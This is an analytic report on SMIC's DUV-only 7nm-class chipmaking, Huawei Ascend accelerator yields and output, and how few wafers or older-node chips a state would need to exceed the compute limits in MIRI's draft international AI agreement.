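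N+3's smallest wiring pitch makes the process look more advanced than it is. That pitch is 32.5 nm, close to the 30 nm that the IRDS roadmap expects of a 5nm process and tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's current laptop processors, which are made on 18A, a far more advanced process. But it is the pitch of the lowest layer, which only connects transistors within a cell. The third layer carries signals between cells, and its pitch on N+3 is 40 nm, the same as on TSMC's 7nm generation. Overall, N+3 is 38 percent less dense than the high-density version of 18A.

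Performance doesn't justify the label either. The Kirin 9030 Pro runs about as fast as the best Android phones of three years earlier. Apple's low-power core does 20 percent more integer work than Huawei's fastest core and draws 1 watt, compared with 4.5 for Huawei's. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's core design, so it doesn't measure the process alone. But a difference of this kind would still matter to buyers of AI accelerators, who pay for electricity as well as chips.

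N+3 is best described as a dense 7nm-class process with one wiring layer at nearly 5nm dimensions. The term "5nm-class" is better reserved for a process whose standard cells reach about 138 million transistors per mm², and SMIC is not known to have shipped one.

It may do so with the next generation. Ahmad and Wagner estimate densities of 137.8 and 163.6 million transistors per mm² for N+4 and N+5, the two DUV-only successors they sketch. N+4 would reach its density with a cell height of 198 nm and a gate pitch of 54 nm. These are one firm's estimates for unannounced products, and they don't account for yield.

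In 2026 Huawei presented a plan to stack layers of logic, and it expects to reach 295 million transistors per mm² by 2031. That figure counts every layer above the same patch of package, so it can rise without any improvement in lithography. By the same method, two stacked layers of N+3 would reach up to 227 million, and Ahmad and Wagner calculate that an AMD accelerator due in 2026 would reach about 460 million.

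### Where the 20 percent and the 40 to 50 percent come from

*The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, estimates that SMIC's 5nm process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20 percent. The evidence for these figures is weaker than it looks. The paper argues for tighter controls on DUV machines and presents the higher cost and low yields as a penalty that Chinese companies are willing to accept.

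Their only citation for that sentence is *SMIC Reportedly On Track to Finalize 5 nm Process in 2025*, a March 2025 news item by T0@st. It relays a social media post by a leaker known as Jukanlosreve, who was summarising a report by the South Korean brokerage Kiwoom Securities. The post does put the cost 40 to 50 percent above TSMC's, but it gives the yield as roughly one-third of TSMC's and does not include the figure of 20 percent. It also links the 5nm process to Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator, which SMIC in fact makes on N+2.

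Before SMIC had begun 5nm production, Park Yoo-ak, an analyst at the brokerage Kiwoom, forecast that its yield would be less than one-third of TSMC's, or around 30 percent compared with more than 90, and that its price would be 50 percent higher. The Korean outlet Chosun Biz quoted him in an article that SemiWiki reposted. TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025), relaying another website, soon attributed the same numbers to "industry sources" rather than to Park.

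The numbers also predate Kiwoom's report. The Financial Times published nearly identical ones in early 2024, and Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei* repeats them. Three people connected to Chinese chip designers told the newspaper that SMIC charged 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC for 5nm and 7nm products. The newspaper also reported a yield below one-third of TSMC's, but for SMIC's 7nm process. Kiwoom may have reached the same figures independently. If it did not, a two-year-old claim about prices and 7nm yields has been repeated as a claim about 5nm costs and yields.

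The 20 percent figure probably comes from a different source. In November 2024 Reuters reported a yield of about 20 percent for the Ascend 910C, according to Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024). If Fedasiuk and Torres used that number, they applied the yield of a very large 7nm chip to a 5nm process that did not yet exist.

One Chinese tipster gave a more optimistic figure of 60 to 70 percent for SMIC's 5nm yield, but Wccftech reports that Jukanlosreve's source in China said this was made up. The tipster's figure deserves no more weight than the pessimistic ones, and probably less.

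### Why yield depends on the size of the chip

None of these figures comes with a chip size, and without one a yield means very little. Suppose that fatal defects fall at random on a wafer, with an average of D per square centimetre. A die with an area of A square centimetres then has A × D defects on average. The probability that it has none, which is the yield, is

yield = exp(−A × D)

The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 mm², or 1.4 cm². At 0.2 defects per cm², each die has 0.28 defects on average, and about 76 percent of the dies work. At the same defect density, a 665 mm² die, roughly the size of the logic die in Huawei's Ascend accelerators, has 1.33 defects on average, and only about 26 percent work.

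| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 140 mm² die | Yield of a 665 mm² die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 89% | 59% |
| 0.10 | 87% | 51% |
| 0.14 | 82% | 39% |
| 0.20 | 76% | 26% |
| 0.24 | 71% | 20% |
| 0.86 | 30% | 0.3% |

The last row helps test the Kiwoom forecast, because a 30 percent yield could describe either a failed process or a workable one, depending on which chip it refers to. If it referred to a phone chip, only about one accelerator die in 300 would work. A 300 mm wafer holds about 80 such dies, so SMIC would need nearly four wafers to get one good die, and nobody would build accelerators that way. If it referred to an accelerator die, a phone chip on the same process would have a respectable yield of nearly 78 percent.

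Comparisons with TSMC have the same weakness. A 90 percent yield on a phone chip and a 60 percent yield on an accelerator imply almost the same defect density, so comparing SMIC's accelerator yield with TSMC's phone-chip yield greatly overstates the difference between the two companies.

The formula usually underestimates the yield of large chips, for two reasons. Real defects tend to cluster, so more of them land on dies that would have failed anyway. Accelerators also contain many identical cores, so the maker can switch off a faulty one and sell the rest. Nvidia sells the H100 with 132 of its 144 processing blocks switched on. However, the formula ignores chips that work but run too slowly or use too much power, which slight misalignment between exposures can cause. Any yield Huawei quotes for its accelerators may also depend on how many faulty cores it tolerates.

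### Newer estimates for Ascend accelerators

Yield reports about the Ascend line are more useful because they concern products that Huawei sells and a die of roughly known size. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that Huawei had raised the yield of its latest AI chips to nearly 40 percent. As quoted by Wccftech, the report cites two people with knowledge of the matter and puts the yield a year earlier at 20 percent. According to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025), the improvement made the Ascend line profitable for the first time, and Huawei was aiming for 60 percent, the industry standard for similar chips. Tsai and Li identify the process as N+2 in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*.

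For a 665 mm² die, yields of 20, 40 and 60 percent correspond to about 0.24, 0.14 and 0.08 defects per cm². Doubling the yield from 20 to 40 percent would have required SMIC to remove a little over 40 percent of its fatal defects, which is plausible for a process in its second year of volume production.

The reported yields are hard to reconcile. Reuters gave 20 percent for the Ascend 910C only three months before the Financial Times gave nearly 40, and Trivium China adds that the older 910B reportedly reached 50. The figures for the two products may measure different things, because "yield" can mean the share of good dies on a wafer or the share of good finished products, and the second can be much lower. TrendForce says the 910C essentially combines two 910B chips. If each die had a 50 percent chance of working and Huawei packaged them in pairs without testing them first, only 25 percent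 of the pairs would work. Manufacturers normally test dies before packaging to avoid this, so this is only a possible explanation.

In March 2026 a Reuters report, carried by Business Standard as *China readies 7nm chip production in efforts to boost tech self-sufficiency*, cited analysts who still considered SMIC's 7nm yields weak, but it gave no figure. No reliable public yield figure is known for N+3. That process needs more patterning steps than N+2, so its defect density was probably higher at first. SMIC also has to align those steps on older equipment. According to heise online, a DUV machine that ASML is still allowed to sell to China has an overlay accuracy of 1.6 nm, while ASML's latest model achieves less than 1 nm.

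### What a working die costs

A foundry such as SMIC normally sells whole wafers, so its customer bears the loss from bad dies. The cost of a working die is the price of the wafer divided by the number of good dies on it. Park confuses wafer price with die cost when he explains that SMIC's price would be 50 percent higher because of low yield. At one-third of TSMC's yield, each working die would cost three times as much even if the wafers cost the same.

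The 2024 price premium and the 2025 Ascend yield allow a rough estimate of what Huawei pays per working die. If SMIC charges 40 to 50 percent more per wafer than TSMC and its yield on accelerator dies is 40 percent, compared with 60 percent at TSMC, each working die costs Huawei 2.1 to 2.25 times what it would cost at TSMC. If SMIC's yield is only 20 percent, the ratio is 4.2 to 4.5. The true ratio is probably closer to the lower range, although every input is secondhand.

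Even a large ratio may not matter much to a determined buyer. Suppose a wafer holds 80 dies and costs $20,000, a figure chosen only for illustration. Each good die then costs $625 at a 40 percent yield and $1,250 at a 20 percent yield. Complete accelerators sell for many thousands of dollars, and much of their cost is memory and packaging. Low yield therefore limits how many accelerators a fab can supply more than it limits whether buyers can afford them.

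SMIC's accounts don't show whether N+2 or N+3 makes money by itself, because they combine 7nm wafers with a much larger volume of older products. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* reports that SMIC's net profit nearly tripled to $479.2 million in the second quarter of 2026 and its gross margin reached 25.3 percent. Those results show that the company as a whole can absorb the cost of an expensive process. Co-chief executive Zhao Haijun told analysts that SMIC's prices were still well below industry-leading ones. That doesn't necessarily contradict the reported premium, because he was speaking about the whole company and attributed most of the growth in demand to chips other than processors and graphics chips.

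The role of subsidies is also unknown, though heise online considers N+3 probably impossible without them. When the Financial Times asked Douglas Fuller, a specialist on China's chip industry, about SMIC's 5nm plans in 2024, he wondered whether they were only a demonstration for the Chinese government, but said they could succeed "if money is no object". An AI agreement should plan for money being no object, because a government that wanted accelerators badly enough to evade a treaty would not be deterred by a die that cost twice as much.

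### The spread to Hua Hong

In August 2026, Tom's Hardware described SMIC as the only Chinese foundry mass-producing 7nm-class chips. A second may soon join it. Ahmad and Wagner state that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes, on government orders, to the group that includes Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. Neither company is known to have confirmed this.

There is better evidence that the group is preparing some kind of 7nm process. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters in March 2026 that its contract chipmaking business, Huali Microelectronics, was readying one at Fab 6 in Shanghai. According to Business Standard, development began there in 2025 with help from Chinese equipment suppliers, including Huawei-backed SiCarrier. Two of Reuters' sources said the planned initial capacity was a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. One said that Biren, a Chinese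 AI chip designer that lost access to TSMC after the United States blacklisted it in 2023, was already using the line to make test versions of a design.

Reuters could not determine how Hua Hong had acquired the technology, how efficient the process was or which major suppliers had helped. Three of its sources said that Huawei was collaborating on the project. A licence from SMIC would explain how Hua Hong acquired the technology, but so would engineers and process knowledge from Huawei. SemiAnalysis had already reported in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that Huawei was building its own fabs and working with SMIC on process technology.

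In April 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered several equipment companies to stop certain shipments to two Hua Hong plants, Fab 6 and Fab 8a, according to a Reuters article carried by Newsmax, *US Halts Chip Tool Shipments to China's Hua Hong* (2026). US officials believed that these plants might make China's most sophisticated chips. Other sources told Reuters that Huawei planned to move part of its AI chip production there from SMIC. The order does not prove that either plant had a working 7nm line.

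The two plants also show that outsiders can learn little from a company's own description. When the order went out, Huali's website listed Fab 6 as a 28nm and 22nm plant and did not mention Fab 8a, which Reuters' sources believed was under construction.

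## Could fabs without EUV supply enough AI accelerators to matter?

TSMC has already made a world-leading AI accelerator without EUV. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, was the standard chip for training large models until the H100 replaced it. TSMC made the A100 on N7, its first 7nm process, and Nvidia reports a die size of 826 mm² and 54.2 billion transistors. N7 used only DUV machines. TSMC (2019) announced a later variant, N7+, as the industry's first commercially available EUV technology.

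By outside estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on roughly 25,000 A100s and used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is 20 times the limit on training runs in MIRI's draft.

In 2018, when TSMC began volume production on N7, an EUV-only threshold would have covered at most a few development lines. By 2020 TSMC had EUV machines for N7+. If some of them were in the same fab as the A100's production line, that fab would have had to be declared, but only because of a different product. A fab that ran only N7 would have had nothing to declare, and SMIC's fabs are in that position today.

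### Whose dies are in Huawei's accelerators?

Huawei's Ascend AI accelerators are poor evidence of what SMIC can do, because TSMC made many of their logic dies. Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, but according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and models, it later bought about $500 million of TSMC's 7nm wafers through a company called Sophgo. SemiAnalysis counts more than 2.9 million dies from this source. The Ascend 910B has one logic die and the 910C has two. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* estimates that the TSMC dies were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs.

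SMIC was making Ascend dies in the same period, but analysts have revised their estimates of how many. *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), estimated that SMIC had run tens of thousands of wafers of the main Ascend die and that TSMC's contribution was small by comparison. A year later, SemiAnalysis concluded that Ascend production in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without the TSMC dies. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute also say that most of the 2025 accelerators used TSMC dies. A 910C teardown cited by Epoch AI found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

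The Ascend 950, which entered mass production in early 2026, is a much better test. SMIC makes its logic dies on N+3, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Huawei also shrank the chip's two dies from about 665 mm² each in the 910C to about 400 mm² each in the 950, which suits a fab with many defects. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the change. At 0.2 defects per cm², the smaller die would raise the yield from 26 to 45 percent.

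### How many accelerators Huawei makes

SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 that year, and its median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million. The Wall Street Journal also reported 1.5 million for 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, according to a Taiwanese summary of its story, 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*.

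These estimates are not fully independent. Epoch AI builds its 2026 total from the memory available for each type of chip, and half of that total comes from a reported Huawei plan to make 750,000 units of the 950PR. The Journal's sources gave the same number for the 950. Epoch AI also takes its figures for Chinese memory production from SemiAnalysis. The 2026 total is therefore best read as Huawei's plan, plus a finding that there is probably enough memory to carry it out.

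Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that Huawei admitted at its September conference that supply was falling short of demand, even as it moved the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters.

Epoch AI estimates that the 1.5 million Ascends have the computing power of 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in the same year, so Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 percent at the edges of the uncertainty range. The conversion uses peak arithmetic speed on paper, and Huawei probably does worse in practice because its software is much less mature.

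### What ninety DUV machines could print

China's stock of lithography machines could support far more production than this. Fedasiuk and Torres start from ASML's 2024 sales of 129 DUV immersion machines. Chinese buyers accounted for 70 percent of immersion sales, which gives about 90 machines. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire 2025), testimony to a committee of the US Congress, gives the same two figures and adds that China bought only 15 to 20 machines a year in 2021 and 2022. Both counts probably come from the same sales data, so the second adds little independent support.

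Most of the 90 machines can expose between 275 and 330 wafers an hour. The American Enterprise Institute estimate gives each one a ceiling of 2.4 million passes a year, or about 216 million for all 90, where a pass is one exposure of one whole wafer. The per-machine ceiling equals 275 wafers an hour for every hour of the year, which no fab achieves because machines stop for maintenance and wait for wafers.

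Fedasiuk and Torres note that a 7nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps and that a DUV fab must double or quadruple the dozen or so most critical ones. They conclude that the 90 machines could sustain "several million" wafer starts, but don't show the calculation. Eighty steps plus 12 to 36 extra exposures makes 92 to 116 passes per wafer, so 216 million passes would cover 1.9 to 2.3 million wafers a year. To reach "several million", fabs would have to print coarser layers on other machines, as they commonly do, and run the immersion machines without a break. If the immersion machines ran at half their maximum output and each wafer took 100 passes, they would process about 1.1 million wafers a year, or 90,000 a month.

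Even that lower figure exceeds SMIC's estimated capacity. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC could make 45,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. Other figures are lower. Tom's Hardware describes a plan to raise 7nm and 5nm production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies it started at about 20,000. 聯合新聞網, citing the Journal, gives a 2025 figure of about 30,000 a month for all Chinese makers of advanced wafers, with a goal of more than 500,000 by 2030.

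Many of the 90 machines must also have gone to memory fabs and to plants that make 28nm chips. But the boundary between those plants and the advanced ones is weak. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC buildings joined by an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them. One was under US sanctions for advanced work, while the other could import equipment freely because it officially ran only older processes. A machine sold for 28nm production in the second building could therefore print 7nm layers on wafers sent over from the first.

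Huawei's needs are small compared with any of these numbers. Fedasiuk and Torres compare China's capacity with a target of 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. If each wafer gives 20 to 40 good dies, SMIC would need 40,000 to 80,000 wafers. If each wafer takes 100 passes and the machines run at half their theoretical speed, three to seven machines could do all the immersion work. China would still have enough machines even if the institute's estimate of total capacity were ten times too high.

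Huawei's target of 1.6 million dies is out of date. MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg, reports that the target included dies already in stock, so SMIC would have had to make fewer. Huawei's plans have since grown. Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which need 2.14 million new dies. About 140 of these smaller dies fit on a wafer, so at a 45 percent yield SMIC would need about 34,000 wafers a year, or fewer than 3,000 a month. That is roughly 5 percent of SMIC's capacity by SemiAnalysis's estimate, and perhaps 15 percent by the lowest estimate.

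The main weakness of this estimate is that it counts only lithography machines. Multipatterning also depends on etching and deposition tools, and the United States has cut off SMIC's most advanced fab from American ones. McGuire doubts that China can make 5nm chips in quantity without EUV and those tools. He also thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML's engineers. Fedasiuk and Torres say the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months. Neither problem affects 7nm production while the existing tools work and the engineers keep servicing them.

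### One percent of a very large number

The American Enterprise Institute paper also puts China's current production at only 1 to 2 percent of the capacity of the US-led chip industry. This is consistent with the paper's warning, which is about how much China's machines could make. Low yield, scarce memory and competing uses for the wafers account for much of the gap.

A share of 1 to 4 percent puts Chinese AI companies at a large disadvantage to American ones, because they cannot train or serve as many models. Under an agreement like MIRI's draft, however, inspectors would monitor the other 96 to 99 percent, and no one could use it for a prohibited training run. The absolute amount of unmonitored computing power would then matter more than its share of the total. Huawei's expected 2026 output of 880,000 H100-equivalents would fill 55,000 clusters of the largest size that the draft leaves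 unmonitored.

### From wafers to a training run

A rough calculation shows how few wafers a violation would take. It uses the 910C, whose logic dies measure about 665 mm² each. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is

dies per wafer = πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of the die. The second term removes the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer the result is 106 − 26, or about 80 dies. Reported yields for SMIC's Ascend dies range from 20 to 50 percent, which would mean 16 to 40 good dies per wafer. The calculation assumes 20 to 40, and so 10 to 20 accelerators.

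The usual figure for a 910C's speed is 780 trillion operations a second (TFLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI's totals are consistent with it. Each Ascend 950 counts as about 0.51 H100-equivalents, so the 1.07 million expected in 2026 account for about 541,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents. Dividing the rest among the 430,000 910Cs in the forecast gives 0.79 each. An H100 performs 989 TFLOP/s on the same measure, so each 910C would perform about 780 TFLOP/s.

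During training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 35 percent utilisation, a reasonable figure for a well-run cluster, one 910C performs

780 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.35 × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 8.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations a year.

The table gives the number of accelerators and wafers needed to reach four levels of training compute if each training run can take a year. Scher and colleagues supply the first three levels, including the estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. The fourth is close to outside estimates for Grok 4, which xAI released later that year.

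| Level | What it corresponds to | 910Cs | Wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents | Largest unmonitored cluster in MIRI's draft | 20 | 1 to 2 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Limit on training in MIRI's draft | 116 | 6 to 12 |
| 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations | DeepSeek-R1 | 464 | 23 to 46 |
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Grok 4 | 58,000 | 3,000 to 6,000 |

Fabs move wafers in sealed carriers that usually hold 25, enough to supply the logic for 250 to 500 accelerators. In a year, those accelerators could do two to four times the computation allowed by the draft's training limit. SMIC could make the logic for a training run the size of Grok 4's in two to nine days, depending on which estimate of its capacity is right. Even the line that Hua Hong is reportedly preparing, at a few thousand wafers a month, could make it in a month or two.

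Several of the assumptions favour the violator. Some finished packages fail, and applying the 80 percent packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes for earlier Ascends would raise every wafer count by a quarter. Utilisation of 35 percent may also be too high. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. A run on 58,000 accelerators would be harder still, since the largest Huawei system now shipping joins 384 of them in one high-speed network.

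At 10 percent utilisation, a training run at the limit in MIRI's draft would take 20 to 41 wafers, and the largest run would take 10,000 to 20,000. Even on the lowest estimate of its capacity, SMIC could make enough wafers for the largest run in a month. These difficulties would slow a state trying to match the largest companies more than a state trying to exceed the draft's limit, because 116 accelerators would fit inside a single existing Huawei system.

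### Would cost rule it out?

The cost of making accelerators this way is small for a government, even if each one is expensive. At the illustrative price of $20,000 a wafer, 6,000 wafers cost $120 million. The finished accelerators would cost more, about $1.2 billion for 58,000 chips at the roughly $20,000 each that Epoch AI assumes for an Ascend 950DT. Huawei expects ten times that much revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The 116 accelerators needed to reach the draft's training limit would cost about $2.3 million.

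Huawei's chips also compete better on price than the gap in technology suggests. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia's B300 offers about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's 950DT, but the two chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more for some work. These are selling prices, so they are a poor guide to what SMIC and Huawei spend to make each chip.

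The Chinese state can cover any losses at the country's advanced logic fabs. Patel and colleagues judge that these fabs would not be viable without subsidies, but that the subsidies are tiny compared with what China has spent on electric cars, steel and solar panels. They put state funding for Huawei at $30 billion in a single year. They also estimate that Huawei's network of fabs would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, which would make Huawei the world's fourth-largest buyer.

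The Chinese government can also create customers for domestic chips. 聯合新聞網, citing the Journal, reports that regulators privately told Chinese companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, and that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned large AI users that anyone who refused domestic chips was a traitor. Buyers with no alternative will pay higher prices to cover the cost of low yields, and the price of the 950PR has reportedly risen by about 20 percent.

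### If memory is the bottleneck, does logic need watching?

A better objection is that Huawei runs out of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before it runs out of logic dies. If so, an agreement could monitor HBM and leave DUV logic fabs alone.

There is good evidence that China is short of HBM. Chinese firms accumulated about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, according to SemiAnalysis, including 7 million from Samsung in the month between the announcement of US controls and their enforcement. A 910C uses eight stacks, so these were enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was expected to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000. SemiAnalysis calculated that with unlimited HBM, China's logic capacity could have supported more than 5 million 910Cs that year. It also noted that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls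 on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines.

On that basis, SemiAnalysis predicted in September 2025 that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 unless it obtained more foreign HBM. Huawei now plans to make more than that, largely because it designed a chip, the 950PR, that doesn't need HBM. Epoch AI infers that the 950PR uses a cheaper, slower kind of memory that CXMT already makes plenty of. The 950PR accounts for half of the forecast for 2026, while accelerators that use Chinese HBM account for 240,000 units.

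The substitute memory gives the 950PR half the bandwidth of the 910C, and Huawei intends the chip for the stage in which a model processes a prompt, where bandwidth matters least. SemiAnalysis considers such memory unsuitable for training leading models with current methods. An inspectorate that monitored only HBM would therefore detect the best training chips but miss half of Huawei's output, and it would have to assume that nobody could find a way to train on the chips it missed.

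Memory would limit a treaty violation less than it limits a national industry. The 58,000 accelerators for a training run the size of Grok 4's would need about 464,000 memory stacks. That is less than 4 percent of China's stockpile of foreign stacks, and less than a quarter of what SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make in 2026. The 116 accelerators for a run at the draft's training limit would need fewer than a thousand stacks.

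The HBM shortage should also ease. Epoch AI uses forecasts in which CXMT raises its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. It estimates that Nvidia could have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, but only 11 times as much in 2028. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Epoch AI adds that if Huawei paired more computing power with each gigabyte of memory, SMIC's wafer output could become the limit instead. MIRI's draft is meant to last for decades if necessary, so a rule based on the 2026 bottleneck could soon apply to the wrong factories.

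Some people in China already think logic is the bottleneck. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that production capacity, particularly for advanced processes, would be the main constraint on Chinese AI chips from 2026 to 2028, according to 聯合新聞網. He buys chips rather than making them, so he may not see where the shortage starts, but his view is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's forecast that SMIC would have dies to spare.

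Packaging seems less likely to be a bottleneck. Epoch AI regards it as one of China's strengths. Companies such as JCET and Tongfu have decades of experience assembling chips for foreign customers, and US export controls leave out much of the equipment for advanced bonding. However, MEXC News reports that Bloomberg's sources blamed part of the shortage of 910Cs on the difficulty of joining two dies.

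Finally, logic dies can be stored for later use. In 2025, Huawei was still building accelerators from dies that TSMC had made before the supply was cut off. If inspectors monitored memory but ignored DUV logic fabs, SMIC could legally stockpile Ascend dies, and Huawei could build them into accelerators once it obtained the memory.

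## How far down the range of nodes must declarations reach?

SMIC's 7nm-class lines can supply enough accelerators to break an agreement like MIRI's draft, so a duty to declare has to extend at least to 7nm-class nodes. Fabs can also make accelerators on older processes, but the same training run then takes more chips and more electricity. A rule could safely stop at the node where a violator could no longer afford or hide the extra chips and electricity. That node depends mainly on how much computing the agreement has to prevent.

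### Five NVIDIA accelerators on five processes

TSMC made NVIDIA's V100 on a 12nm process in 2017, the A100 on 7nm in 2020 and the H100 on a 4nm-class process in 2022. All three logic dies are slightly larger than 800 square millimetres, so comparing them shows what NVIDIA could get from roughly the same silicon area on each process. NVIDIA (2019) lists the V100 at 300 watts and 125 TFLOP/s in 16-bit matrix arithmetic. NVIDIA's *A100 Datasheet* gives 400 watts and 312 TFLOP/s. The H100 draws 700 watts, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator*, and Scher and colleagues put its speed at 989 TFLOP/s in their definition of an H100-equivalent.

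At 35 percent utilisation, the same assumption as for Huawei's 910C, a V100 that trains for a year performs

125 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.35 × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations.

A training run at the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would therefore need about 725 V100s and draw about 220 kW. The table also includes two older NVIDIA chips, the P100 and the M40. NVIDIA (2020) gives the figures for the P100. NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a set of conference slides, gives the M40's speed, and Exxact's *A Brief Introduction of the New NVIDIA Tesla V100* gives its power.

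| Accelerator | Process | TFLOP/s | Watts | Needed for 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a year | Needed for 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 4nm class | 989 | 700 | 92 chips, 64 kW | 46,000 chips, 32 MW |
| A100 | 7nm | 312 | 400 | 290 chips, 116 kW | 145,000 chips, 58 MW |
| V100 | 12nm | 125 | 300 | 725 chips, 220 kW | 360,000 chips, 110 MW |
| P100 | 16nm | 21.2 | 300 | 4,300 chips, 1.3 MW | 2.1 million chips, 640 MW |
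| M40 | 28nm | 6.8 | 250 | 13,000 chips, 3.3 MW | 6.6 million chips, 1.7 GW |

Replacing H100s with V100s takes about eight times as many chips but only 3.4 times as much power. Replacing V100s with M40s takes 18 times as many chips and 15 times as much power.

AI companies have already trained large models on 12nm chips such as the V100. OpenAI used V100s to train GPT-3 with about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, almost a third of the limit for new models in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The limit is lower for further training of existing models, at 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which about 70 V100s could reach in a year.

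Cost does not clearly separate the nodes either, since a government that could afford the H100s could also afford the V100s. Scher and colleagues price 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 92 would cost about $2.9 million and 46,000 about $1.4 billion. If a state could build a V100-class accelerator for $5,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, 725 would cost $3.6 million and 360,000 would cost $1.8 billion. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would cost about $76 million a year for the larger V100 cluster and $22 million for the larger H100 cluster.

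The table understates the power that older chips would need, for two reasons. It counts only the accelerators' power, although servers, networking and cooling add roughly 40 percent. It also assumes that 360,000 V100s could work together as efficiently as 725. At 10 percent utilisation, the larger run would need about 1.3 million V100s and 380 MW. The smaller run would need about 2,500 V100s and 760 kW, which is still an ordinary load for a commercial building.

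### How much of the gap comes from the node?

Newer accelerators are faster partly because they have better transistors and partly because NVIDIA uses the transistors better. An agreement needs to separate the two, because a designer can adapt a newer design to an older process. NVIDIA's slides break down a thousandfold increase over ten years in how fast a single chip runs models. Smaller number formats contributed a factor of about 16, more complex instructions about 12.5, and the move from 28nm to 5nm only about 2.5. Those factors multiply to 500, and sparsity, a method of skipping half the multiplications in suitable networks, would account for the remaining doubling. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, gives the same figure for the manufacturing process.

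NVIDIA designs chips but has other companies manufacture them, so it has some interest in crediting design. Its specifications partly support the claim. The P100 and V100 have almost the same density, about 25 and 26 million transistors per mm², and the same 300-watt limit, but the V100 is nearly six times as fast at 16-bit matrix arithmetic. A little of that gain comes from the V100's die, which is one-third larger. Most of the rest comes from tensor cores, which the P100 lacks. These are circuits that multiply and add whole blocks of numbers in one instruction.

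The step from the V100 to the A100 shows the opposite. The A100 has 2.6 times as many transistors on a die of nearly the same size, and it is 2.5 times as fast. Speed per transistor therefore hardly changed, and this one process step contributed about as much as NVIDIA credits to process improvements over the whole decade. The discrepancy probably comes from how NVIDIA classifies the gains. Each A100 tensor core does four times as many operations per cycle as a V100 tensor core. NVIDIA can count this as a gain from complex instructions, even though the 7nm process supplied the transistors needed for it. Moving a modern design back to 28nm would probably slow it by more than a factor of 2.5.

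The H100 is 3.2 times as fast as the A100 but has only 1.5 times as many transistors, so its speed per transistor is roughly double. Some of that improvement is available on 7nm. Huawei's 910C performs about 390 TFLOP/s per 665 mm² die, 55 percent more per square millimetre than the A100, which is made on a process of the same class.

Support for smaller number formats does not depend on the node. The H100 can train with 8-bit numbers at about twice its 16-bit speed, whereas the V100's tensor cores have no 8-bit mode. This widens the gap between the two chips from eight times to about sixteen, but a designer could put 8-bit multipliers on a 12nm chip. The draft counts operations in whichever way gives the higher total, so training in 8-bit numbers would not lower the count and would only help a violator reach the limit sooner.

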